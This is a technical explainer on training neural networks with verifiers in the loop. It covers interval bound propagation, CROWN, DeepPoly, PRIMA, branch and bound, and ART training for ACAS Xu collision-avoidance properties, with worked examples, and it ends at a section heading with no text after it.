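# Training neural networks with a verifier in the loop: DeepPoly, PRIMA, CROWN and networks that are correct by construction

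## What it means to train a network with a verifier in the loop

Verifier-in-the-loop training is a way to produce a neural network together with a mathematical proof that it has a stated property. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has such a property for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. Developers have mostly run verifiers on finished networks, but verifier-in-the-loop methods run them during training, while the network can still change. Researchers have used these methods for aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers, and the controllers of drones and other vehicles.

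A neural network is a function that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix, adds constants, and usually applies a nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The matrix entries and the constants are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. Developers then test the network on other examples. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that such testing measures average performance, while a robust system must also perform acceptably in the worst case.

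Reasoning about a network's worst case requires a definition of failure. A safety property provides one by pairing a set of inputs with a constraint that the output must meet for every input in the set. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example from driving. A car's radar measures an object's relative speed v, which ranges from −5 to 5 and is positive when the object approaches, and its direction as an angle a. A network turns these two numbers into two scores, one for reporting the object and one for ignoring it, and the car acts on the higher score. The car should not ignore an object in front of it that is stationary or coming closer. For this rule, the input set is 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 and 0.5 ≤ a ≤ 2.5, and the constraint is that the reporting score exceeds the ignoring score. The example's untrained network breaks the rule at v = 4 and a = 1, where it gives 1.5 for reporting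 and 5.25 for ignoring. An input like this, which is in the set but whose output violates the constraint, is called a counterexample.

### What a bound can prove

The constraint is easier to work with as a single number. In the radar example, the violation is the ignoring score minus the reporting score, so a positive value means the rule is broken. (A tie also breaks the rule, so strictly one adds a tiny margin.) The property holds if the largest violation over the whole input set is zero or less. Computing that maximum exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method runs in time polynomial in the size of the network.

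Many verifiers therefore compute an upper bound on the largest violation, which is easier than computing the violation itself. Interval bound propagation, CROWN, DeepPoly and PRIMA compute such bounds by enclosing all the values that each layer can take. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A valid upper bound gives a sound test, because if the bound is at or below zero, so is the largest violation, and no counterexample exists.

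Although a negative bound proves that a network obeys the rule, a positive one does not prove that the network breaks it. For the untrained radar network, interval arithmetic places the reporting score between −4.25 and 6.25 and the ignoring score between 0.125 and 7.625, so the bound on the violation is 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and a = 0.5, so this network does break the rule. The bound is too high because the interval calculation lets the neurons vary independently, which includes combinations of values that no input produces. If the true maximum had been −1, the same error of 5.5 would have put the bound at 4.5, and the calculation would not have proved the network safe even though it was.

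How often this happens is hard to know, because the true answer is seldom available for comparison. *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that when a verifier relies on bounds alone, its false negatives, the robust inputs it fails to certify, cannot be observed in practice. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this problem by building networks that a short argument proves safe. In one construction, pairs of neurons compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c), where s is the same for both and b is larger than c. The first is never smaller than the second, so their difference is never negative. The score of the correct class is an average of such differences plus a positive constant, so it is always positive. A verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately can combine the lowest value of the first with the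 highest value of the second and get a negative number. The test included 46 of these networks, all safe, and none of the five leading verifiers gave the right answer on more than 36 of them, with ten minutes allowed for each network.

Given enough time, a complete verifier answers every question with a proof or a counterexample. It usually does this by branch and bound, which splits a hard question into smaller ones until the bounds are tight enough to settle each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest such programs, typically works. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes bounds in one quick pass, and starts splitting only if neither step settles the question. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that it ran out of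 time and the network could be safe or unsafe.

### Three kinds of property

The most studied property is robustness around single data points. For a correctly classified image and a small number ε, the network must assign the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn this from data alone, since the requirement covers inputs outside the data set. Robustness is checked separately for each test image, so researchers report certified accuracy, the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer.

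Other properties, such as the radar rule, cover a whole region of inputs and have a meaning in the application. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks choose among five pieces of advice. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own. The rule doesn't refer to any data point, and a network either satisfies it or doesn't.

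Where a network steers a machine, the property usually concerns behaviour over time. Write x_t for the state of a drone at step t, its position and velocity. The network π chooses a control action from that state, and the laws of motion f then give the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

The requirement might be that from every starting state in some set, the drone reaches a goal without touching an obstacle, or that it always settles at a chosen point. The verifier has to bound the network and the physics together. If it computes the reachable set one step at a time, any looseness at one step enlarges the set the next step starts from.

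Whether a proof obtained in training still applies afterwards depends on the kind of property. If the property is a rule over a region of inputs, training uses that same region, so the last bound computed in training can serve as the proof. An image classifier trains on small regions around the training images, but developers want guarantees about other images, which those proofs do not cover. They therefore have to run a verifier again on every test image.

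### Three places for the verifier

The simplest arrangement is to check the network after training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes how this check can end without a proof. The network may be unsafe, so no sound verifier can prove it safe. Or it may be safe, but a complete verifier would need too much computation and a fast verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) adds that a failed check gives no information on how to change the network so that it passes.

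A counterexample is an input that the network gets wrong, and counterexample-guided training uses such inputs to correct the network. A verifier or a faster search program looks for inputs that violate the desired property, the developer trains the network further until it handles them correctly, and the search begins again. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) contains the basic theorem for this kind of loop, which is that the property holds if the verifier is sound and the loop ends.

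Counterexample-guided repair may never terminate, because each round corrects the network at only finitely many points of an infinite input set, and new violations can appear between them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proved that the loop can fail to terminate for ReLU networks when the input set is unbounded. It left the question open for bounded input sets, which include those in the ACAS Xu rules and image robustness.

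Results with the loop are mixed. When Lin and colleagues retrained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from an external verifier, improvement stopped after 20 passes through the data, and most of the attempts failed to enforce the properties. Boetius and colleagues had more success repairing ACAS Xu networks and a classifier of handwritten digits. They found that repair was faster with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample than with one that looks for the worst. The correction step may partly explain the difference between the two groups' results. Boetius and colleagues treat each counterexample as a constraint that the new weights must satisfy, whereas Lin and colleagues, in their comparison, added the counterexamples to the loss.

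The remaining possibility is to put the verifier's bound into the loss itself. Let W stand for the weights and U(W) for the certified upper bound on the violation over the input set. Training then minimises

L(W) = L_task(W) + λ · max(0, U(W)),

where L_task is the ordinary loss on examples and λ is a positive weight. Suppose the second term reaches zero. Since λ is positive, max(0, U(W)) is zero, so U(W) is at most zero. The true violation at every input in the set is at most U(W), so it too is at most zero everywhere, and the network with weights W satisfies the property. The size of λ plays no part in this argument. It affects only how hard training pulls towards the rule as against accuracy on the examples. If the developer divides the input set into pieces and adds up one such term for each, a total of zero still proves the property, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only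 when all of them are. The proof belongs to the weights for which the verifier computed the bound, and one more training step calls for a fresh computation.

Gradient descent can reduce this loss because the bound is built from ordinary operations, such as matrix multiplications, that let us compute how it changes with each weight. In the radar example, Lin and colleagues brought the term to zero after 11 iterations, splitting the input set into 76 pieces in the process. Dvijotham and colleagues had used an early version of the idea in 2018, combining the task loss with a weighted term based on an upper bound. They trained a second network to supply the numbers that the bound requires. Any numbers it supplies give a valid bound, though poor ones make it looser.

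More recent work extends the zero-loss argument to other settings. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) has a version for systems with random disturbances, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the loss as the test for when to stop. Putting the bound in the loss also seems to make the final check faster. Li and colleagues report that for a model of a drone flying in two dimensions, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

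The argument depends on U being a bound over the whole set. A related family of methods, which *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls property-driven training, translates a logical rule into a differentiable estimate of how nearly the network satisfies it. Such a loss can improve a network a good deal, but Cordeiro and colleagues class it as the weakest form of training for a property. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that standard losses cannot guarantee safety because they evaluate the network at finitely many points. Even a loss of zero therefore does not show that the property holds at other points in the set.

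### What "correct by construction" promises

Lin and colleagues call their networks correct by construction. Their training procedure returns a network only when the bound term is zero and the accuracy is acceptable, so every network it returns has a proof. It may not return one, because gradient descent can get stuck, the bounds can stay too loose, or no weights may exist that satisfy both the rule and the data. In one of their tests, on predicting collisions between two vehicles, training settled in a local minimum with 481 of 500 properties proved.

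Using a verifier during training is not enough to make a network correct by construction. Chaudhury and colleagues use CROWN at every training step, but acknowledge that their penalties may still produce a controller that violates its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) predicted that correctness by construction would be "difficult, if not impossible" in many scenarios, because verification is often undecidable and the environment is hard to model. Both objections apply more to complete systems operating in the world than to a single network with a bounded input set. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a way to build correctness into the form of the network, using a transformation that guarantees a safe result whether or not training succeeds.

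### Why ordinary networks resist proof

A safe network can still be hard to verify, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on examples, regardless of how tightly the outputs can be bounded. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle with a loss term that penalized the volume of the computed reachable sets, weighted at 4 for one controller and 0.05 for the other. The vehicle drove almost the same way with both, but CROWN computed much tighter bounds for the controller trained with the higher weight.

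Much of the difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive over the input set. The verifier must either relax such a neuron and lose precision or consider the two cases separately. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign over the whole input set, the neuron is linear there and the verifier can treat it exactly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that the worst-case work of branch and bound grows like 2 to the power of the number of unstable ReLUs, so ten more can multiply the work by about a thousand.

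Training can greatly reduce the time verification takes. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from a digit classifier already trained on deliberately perturbed images. A complete verifier, given an hour for each image, proved robustness for 19% of the images it tried. The average run took 2,970 of the permitted 3,600 seconds, so most of the failures must have been timeouts. They then trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and removed the smallest weights. The verifier now proved robustness for 89% of the images with a limit of two minutes each, while ordinary test accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

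Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and Troxell and colleagues note that they now handle networks with millions of parameters. But they still fail when the bounds are loose. In the 16 hardest cases from a standard set of digit classifiers, the interval bound was below the smallest safety margin found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin. Training a network for one verifier also doesn't automatically make it easier for another to verify. Xiao and colleagues describe two research groups that had each trained networks to suit their own bounding method, and each method did markedly worse on the other group's networks.

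## How interval bounds, CROWN, DeepPoly and PRIMA compute reachable sets

Bounding methods give different results because they enclose a network's possible outputs in different shapes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses each layer's values in a box. CROWN and DeepPoly bound each neuron between two linear functions of the input. PRIMA adds inequalities that link several neurons at a time. Each shape contains the true reachable set, plus values the network cannot produce.

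A small network shows where the extra values come from. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = a(h₁ + h₂).

The number a is a positive weight that training can change, and the property to verify is that y never exceeds 2.5. If both neurons are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The true maximum of y is therefore 2a, and the network is safe whenever a is at most 1.25. Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons this way is impractical for larger networks.

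### Interval bound propagation

IBP stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and passes them forward through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the step through a layer using each interval's centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. If the layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds constants b, the new centres and radii are

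μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The centre moves like an ordinary input. Each input can shift the result by up to its own radius times the size of its weight, and in the worst case all the shifts go the same way, which is why the radii add up. The ReLU step is easier. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the new ends.

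In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Each z has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2, and each h lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two neurons gives an upper bound of 4a on y, twice the true maximum. The intervals for the individual neurons are exact, since h₁ reaches 2 at the input (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1). But no input makes both of them 2, and separate intervals do not capture this constraint.

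Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this error by merging the last layer with the property. Suppose a classifier gives one class the score h₁ + h₂ and another the score h₁. Bounding each score separately allows a difference of up to 4 − 0 = 4. Subtracting the formulas first leaves h₂, which is at most 2. This works only for the last layer, so the intervals in earlier layers stay as loose as before.

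IBP's main advantage is its speed. It needs two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so bounding the network's outputs over a whole region takes about as long as running the network on two inputs.

### CROWN and DeepPoly

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. DeepPoly uses the same lines, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) gives the two methods a single definition.

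The lines depend on the range of the neuron's input z. Let l be its lower bound and u its upper bound. Only unstable neurons, where l is negative and u is positive, need the two lines. The upper line is

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the ReLU's value at l, which is 0, to its value at u, which is u. No lower straight line stays above the ReLU at both ends.

The lower line passes through the origin with slope 0 or 1. Any slope α between 0 and 1 would be valid, and the area between such a line and the ReLU is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. This is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if u > |l| and slope 0 if u < |l|. If u = |l|, both slopes give the same area, and published definitions differ on which to use.

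In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. CROWN puts the lines into the formula for y and then replaces z₁ and z₂ with their own formulas:

y ≤ a(z₁/2 + 1 + z₂/2 + 1) = a((x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2) = a(x₁ + 2).

The terms in x₂ cancel. Since x₁ is at most 1, the bound on y is 3a. IBP loses this cancellation because it replaces z₁ and z₂ with numerical bounds before adding them. CROWN keeps them as formulas until it reaches the input, then computes the worst case. The bound is still too high because the upper lines are loose in the middle. At the input (1, 0), both neurons have the value 1, but the lines give 1.5 for each.

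In a deeper network, the substitution continues backwards one layer at a time. For an upper bound on the output, the upper line replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient, and the lower line replaces each neuron with a negative coefficient. This gives a bound of the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + d in terms of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit.

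CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but not always. With slope 1, the lower lines in the example give y ≥ a(z₁ + z₂) = 2ax₁, which can be as low as −2a, while IBP gives the correct lower bound of 0. Jovanović and colleagues note that only a few pairs of methods have a provable order of tightness, and that the other pairs are ranked by experiment.

The same procedure works for any operation that fits between two linear functions. For the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use chords and tangents, finding the points of contact by binary search where no formula exists. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that builds on CROWN, also has linear bounds for sines and products, which appear in the laws of motion of drones and vehicles. For example, if p and q both lie between −1 and 1, then pq ≤ q − p + 1. Li and colleagues treat the controller, the physics and the property as one long chain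 of operations and substitute backwards through all of them. This preserves dependencies between the parts, which would be lost if each part were bounded by separate intervals.

### The cost of depth, and CROWN-IBP

Substituting backwards from one output takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. Most of the time goes into computing the bounds l and u, which CROWN needs for each hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. It finds them by treating each hidden neuron as an output and substituting back to the input.

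In a network with L layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes on the order of kn³ operations to bound all the neurons in layer k, so the total grows like L²n³, and doubling the depth quadruples the computation. A forward pass on a single input takes about Ln² operations, so CROWN takes roughly Ln times as many. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 10,000. CROWN is still fast compared with exact methods. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while the exact verifier Reluplex could then take hours on networks of 300. Training, however, repeats the calculation for every example at every step.

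*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which reduces this computation. CROWN-IBP first runs IBP forwards to get l and u for all hidden neurons, then makes a single CROWN pass backwards from the outputs. The backward pass takes as much computation as one forward pass per network output, or about ten forward passes for a ten-class classifier, and the total grows linearly with depth.

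For the two-neuron network, CROWN-IBP gives the same bound as CROWN because the intervals for z₁ and z₂ are exact. The two methods differ when the network has another layer. Suppose a = 1 and we add a neuron g = ReLU(z), where z = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5, to measure how far y exceeds its limit. The true value of g is always 0. IBP bounds z between −2.5 and 1.5, so its upper bound on g is 1.5. CROWN bounds z above by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so its upper bound on g is 0.5. CROWN-IBP uses IBP's range for z to draw the upper line 0.375z + 0.9375, then substitutes backwards to find that z is at most 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.125. This is tighter than IBP's bound because the backward pass lowers the maximum of z, but looser than CROWN's because the line was drawn for too wide a range.

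Zhang and colleagues train with a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP bound and the plain IBP bound, and can shift the weight to the plain IBP bound as training proceeds. This is sound because a weighted average of two valid bounds is also a valid bound.

### Optimised slopes

CROWN sets the slope of each lower line using only the neuron it belongs to, although the best slope depends on the rest of the network. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead treat each slope as a variable between 0 and 1 and adjust it by gradient descent to improve the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any point with a valid result.

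If both lower lines have slope α, the lower bound on y is 2aαx₁, whose minimum is −2aα. Slope 1 gives −2a, and slope 1/2, which the older method Fast-Lin would use here, gives −a. Gradient descent moves α to 0, where the bound is exact. The upper bound on y stays at 3a because both neurons have positive coefficients in y, so the upper bound does not depend on the lower lines.

Verifiers have long used linear programs, which maximise a linear function under linear inequalities, to get the best bound that the lines around single neurons allow. Xu and colleagues point out that, for given values of l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can get a tighter bound because it also optimises the slopes that determine l and u in the hidden layers, whereas the linear program keeps l and u fixed. α-CROWN also runs on graphics processors, which standard linear-program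 solvers make little use of.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a question, α,β-CROWN divides it. One way is to split on a ReLU, treating its active and inactive cases separately. Take the example with a = 1, where the CROWN bound of 3 is above the limit of 2.5, and split on the first neuron. In the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and the bound on y is z₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this branch is safe. In the branch where z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ equals z₁, and the bound is

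x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

which can still reach 3. Splitting this branch on the second neuron leaves y = 2x₁ in one part and y = x₁ + x₂ in the other. Both are at most 2. Three pieces are therefore enough to prove the property, and the largest of their bounds is the true maximum.

Xu and colleagues found that this procedure can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every ReLU, because its linear bounds cover the whole input square, including inputs outside the branch. In the branch where z₁ ≥ 0, for instance, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, which falls to −2 on the square but never below 0 in the branch. Some branches contain no inputs. If the network had another neuron with input z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, no input could satisfy both z₁ ≤ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0, but the calculation might still give that branch a bound above the limit. If every ReLU has already been split, the verifier cannot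 resolve the branch by splitting further. Xu and colleagues ran a linear program in such cases to check whether the branch was empty.

β-CROWN puts the conditions of the branch into the bound itself. Where z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ from a lower bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because the subtraction can only reduce it. For h₁ the result is (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), and choosing β = 1 raises the minimum over the square from −2 to 0. In the empty branch, z₃ and −z₁ would both have to be non-negative, so the verifier may add β(z₃ − z₁) to an upper bound. That expression equals −β. By making β large, the verifier can push the bound below any limit and dismiss the branch without a linear program.

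α,β-CROWN adjusts both sets of variables together by gradient descent. In the experiments of *Beta-CROWN* (2021), optimising both worked best, and β made more difference than α. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), doing without linear programs allows a graphics processor to bound thousands of branches at once.

The other way to divide the problem is to cut up the input set, as Li and colleagues do for controllers. One of their rules multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. In the example the bound is x₁ + 2, where x₂ has coefficient 0, so the rule cuts the range of x₁ in half. CROWN then gives a bound of about 1.33 for the half with x₁ ≤ 0, which proves that half safe, and about 2.67 for the other half.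 Cutting the other half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof.

The bounds improve because narrower ranges of z bring the lines closer to the ReLU. These bounds approach the true maximum of 2 but never reach it, whereas splitting on ReLUs reached it with three pieces. Splitting the input set suits controllers whose state is only a few numbers. For images, which have thousands of inputs, Xu and colleagues split on ReLUs instead.

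### PRIMA's joint constraints

Even the best lines around single neurons give 3a in the example, because relaxing each neuron separately loses the correlations between neurons in the same layer, as Roth (2021) explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) recovers some of these correlations by bounding small, overlapping groups of neurons together, usually three at a time.

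PRIMA first runs a fast verifier such as DeepPoly to bound the inputs a group of neurons can receive. It bounds each neuron's input as well as the sums and differences of those inputs. A group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 such bounds, so a pair has 8 and a group of three has 26. In the example, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The possible values of (z₁, z₂) therefore form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box that IBP uses has twice the area and includes the impossible point (2, 2).

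The next step splits this shape where the ReLUs bend, bounds the outputs in each piece, and joins the pieces again. In the half of the diamond where z₁ ≤ 0, the second neuron satisfies

h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

Since the ReLU is convex, it is enough to check this at the corners (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), where the two sides are equal. In this half h₁ is 0, so h₁ + h₂ has the same bound. In the half where z₁ ≥ 0, the corresponding inequality is h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₂ − z₁)/2, and h₁ equals z₁. Adding z₁ to both sides gives

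h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2

again, so this inequality holds on the whole diamond. Because z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2 and y is at most 2a, the true maximum. CROWN's two upper lines add up to 2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2, which is higher by exactly 1. Müller and colleagues derive the same joint inequality in an example of their own, where the diamond has one corner cut off.

The hard part is joining the pieces, which means computing their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Either corners or inequalities can describe a shape with flat faces. Corners are convenient for computing hulls, because the corners of two shapes determine their hull. But PRIMA requires inequalities, and the computation needed for an exact conversion grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A group of three neurons already has six dimensions, three for the inputs and three for the outputs.

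Müller and colleagues therefore compute the hull approximately, using duality, a transformation that swaps corners with inequalities and hulls with intersections. In the transformed space, they draw lines from corners inside the intersection to corners outside it and record where each line first meets a boundary. This can miss corners of the intersection. Each missed corner corresponds to a missing inequality in the original space, so the enclosure is larger but still sound. The method is exact in up to three dimensions, and PRIMA adds the output variables one at a time so that much of the computation is done in few dimensions. For a group of four ReLUs, the exact calculation takes several minutes and the approximate one less than 50 milliseconds.

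Finally, PRIMA collects the inequalities from all groups and solves linear programs to bound the outputs. A full run therefore consists of a DeepPoly analysis, one hull computation for each group, and the linear programs. Müller and colleagues identify the linear programs as the main bottleneck because their solver runs on a CPU.

### What the bound does to the weights

During training, the looseness of a bound affects the network as well as the proof. In the example, each method proves the property only while its own bound on y is at most 2.5, which limits the weight a:

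| Method | Bound on y | Largest provable a | True maximum of y at that a |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4a | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 3a | about 0.83 | about 1.67 |
| Joint hull of both neurons | 2a | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Suppose the training data fit best with a = 1.2, which is safe because the true maximum is then 2.4. The loss might be

(a − 1.2)² + λ · max(0, ka − 2.5),

where k is 4, 3 or 2 depending on the verifier. With λ = 0.3, the loss is lowest at a = 0.625 for IBP and at about 0.83 for CROWN. With the joint hull, the second term is already zero at a = 1.2 and the weight stays there. At the input (1, 0), where the data call for an output of 2.4, the IBP-trained network gives 1.25. Safety did not require this loss of accuracy. Branch and bound could have proved the property for a = 1.2 with the same three pieces as before.

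A smaller λ does not help. With λ = 0.1 and IBP, training settles at a = 1, where the network is safe and fits the data more closely, but the interval bound of 4 is too loose to prove that it is safe.

In the example, a tighter bound always leads to a better result because gradient descent has only one weight to find. In a larger network, training can also satisfy a loose bound by changing other weights so that the bound becomes tighter, and Gowal and colleagues found that IBP training did this to a surprising degree. Jovanović and colleagues proved that, in general, a provably tighter method can do no worse if training finds the best possible weights. Real training often does not find them, and for image classifiers IBP has often produced better networks than tighter methods.

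### Which steps have gradients

IBP is well suited to gradient descent, because its bound varies continuously with the weights and has a gradient almost everywhere.

Jovanović and colleagues showed that CROWN's bound can jump as the weights change, because the slope of a lower line switches between 0 and 1. In the example with a = 1, adding a small constant b to both z₁ and z₂ changes their range to −2 + b to 2 + b. If b is slightly negative, |l| is larger than u, the lower lines have slope 0, and the lower bound on y is 0. If b is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to about −2. Li and colleagues describe CROWN's linear bound propagation as fully differentiable, and automatic differentiation does give a gradient at nearly every setting of the weights, but the gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect it. CROWN-IBP has the same problem because it uses the same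 rule. A fixed slope would remove this switch but loosen the bounds for some neurons.

Because the choice of where to split in branch and bound has no gradient but the bound on each piece does, a training procedure can choose the pieces first and then lower their bounds. Lin and colleagues did this when they divided the input set of the radar rule.

PRIMA is harder to use in training. Roth notes that any certificate can in principle be used for training if it is differentiable in the network's weights. The value of a linear program usually is, but the hull computation involves many discrete choices, such as which boundary a line meets first. The joint inequality in the example also depends on where the corners of the diamond lie, and any change to the first layer's weights can move them, so training would have to recompute the hulls of all groups after every step. Jovanović and colleagues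 left such methods out of their comparison of training methods because they would require too much computation.

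## Aircraft collision avoidance: training with DeepPoly until every property is proved

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. The table takes seven inputs: the distance and direction of another aircraft, the angle between the two headings, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination, it gives a score to five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Many unmanned aircraft cannot store a table that large, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate it.

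They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of about 13,300 weights. At four bytes per weight, the 45 networks take up about 2.4 megabytes.

An approximation of the table can give unsafe advice where the table would not. *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an exact verifier, also set out ten safety properties for these networks, and researchers still use them. Each network has to satisfy some of the ten. Property 3 is the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* gives its input region:

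- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The other aircraft is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead.
- The headings differ by at least 3.10 radians, so they are almost opposite.
- One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's at least 960.

For every input in this region, some other advice must score better than "clear of conflict". The property does not specify which advice, so the network has to learn that from data.

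Property 2 covers the opposite situation, in which the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and very slow. In this case, "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-scoring advice. The order of the lower scores matters because the system's sensors are imprecise, so it averages each advice's score over all the states the aircraft might be in and picks the advice with the best average.

### How the training works

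Lin and colleagues developed ART (abstraction refinement-guided training) to enforce such properties. ART puts a DeepPoly bound into the loss and splits the input region into smaller pieces as training proceeds.

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from satisfying the constraint. In the radar example, where y₁ is the score for reporting an object and y₂ the score for ignoring it, the loss for a single input is

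max(0, (y₂ − y₁)/√2).

This is the Euclidean distance from the point (y₁, y₂) to the line where the scores are equal. For a whole region, ART uses the largest distance that the verifier's enclosure allows. The interval bound of 11.875 for the untrained network gives a starting loss of 11.875/√2, or about 8.4. If a constraint joins several comparisons with "and", the loss is the largest of their distances, because all of them have to hold. If it joins them with "or", the loss is the smallest, because one is enough. Property 3 is an "or" of four comparisons, one for each alternative to "clear of conflict".

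ART then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the worst-case loss for each piece of the input region and add up the results. Compute the ordinary loss on the training examples as well.
2. If the worst-case total is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
3. Otherwise, change the weights by one gradient step that reduces the sum of the two losses.
4. Cut the pieces with the largest worst-case losses in half, and start again.

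To decide where to cut a piece, ART multiplies the width of each input's range by the gradient of the loss with respect to that range, and cuts along the input with the largest product. α,β-CROWN has a similar rule for splitting the inputs of a trained network. ART applies its rule during training, so the pieces and the network adapt to each other.

The radar example shows why splitting helps. Halving both input ranges gives four pieces, on which interval arithmetic bounds y₂ − y₁ by 3.125, 5.375, 6.875 and 9.125. The upper bound for the whole region therefore falls from 11.875 to 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375, so one round of splitting removes half of the error. A gradient step on the tighter bounds is less influenced by violations that cannot happen.

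Splitting also gives safety more weight relative to accuracy. Each piece now counts separately, so the four bounds add up to 24.5, about twice the bound for the undivided region. The weight grows with the number of pieces (the radar example ended with 76), but bounds that add up to zero still prove the property.

For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used DeepPoly in place of intervals. They split up to 200 pieces at a time, creating up to 5,000 before first changing the weights, and trained for at most 100 passes through the data. The last DeepPoly bound also serves as the final proof. *Training with Hard Constraints* likewise divides the state space into pieces and bounds them with intervals. Others have split regions during training to prove that controllers are stable.

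### What ART achieved

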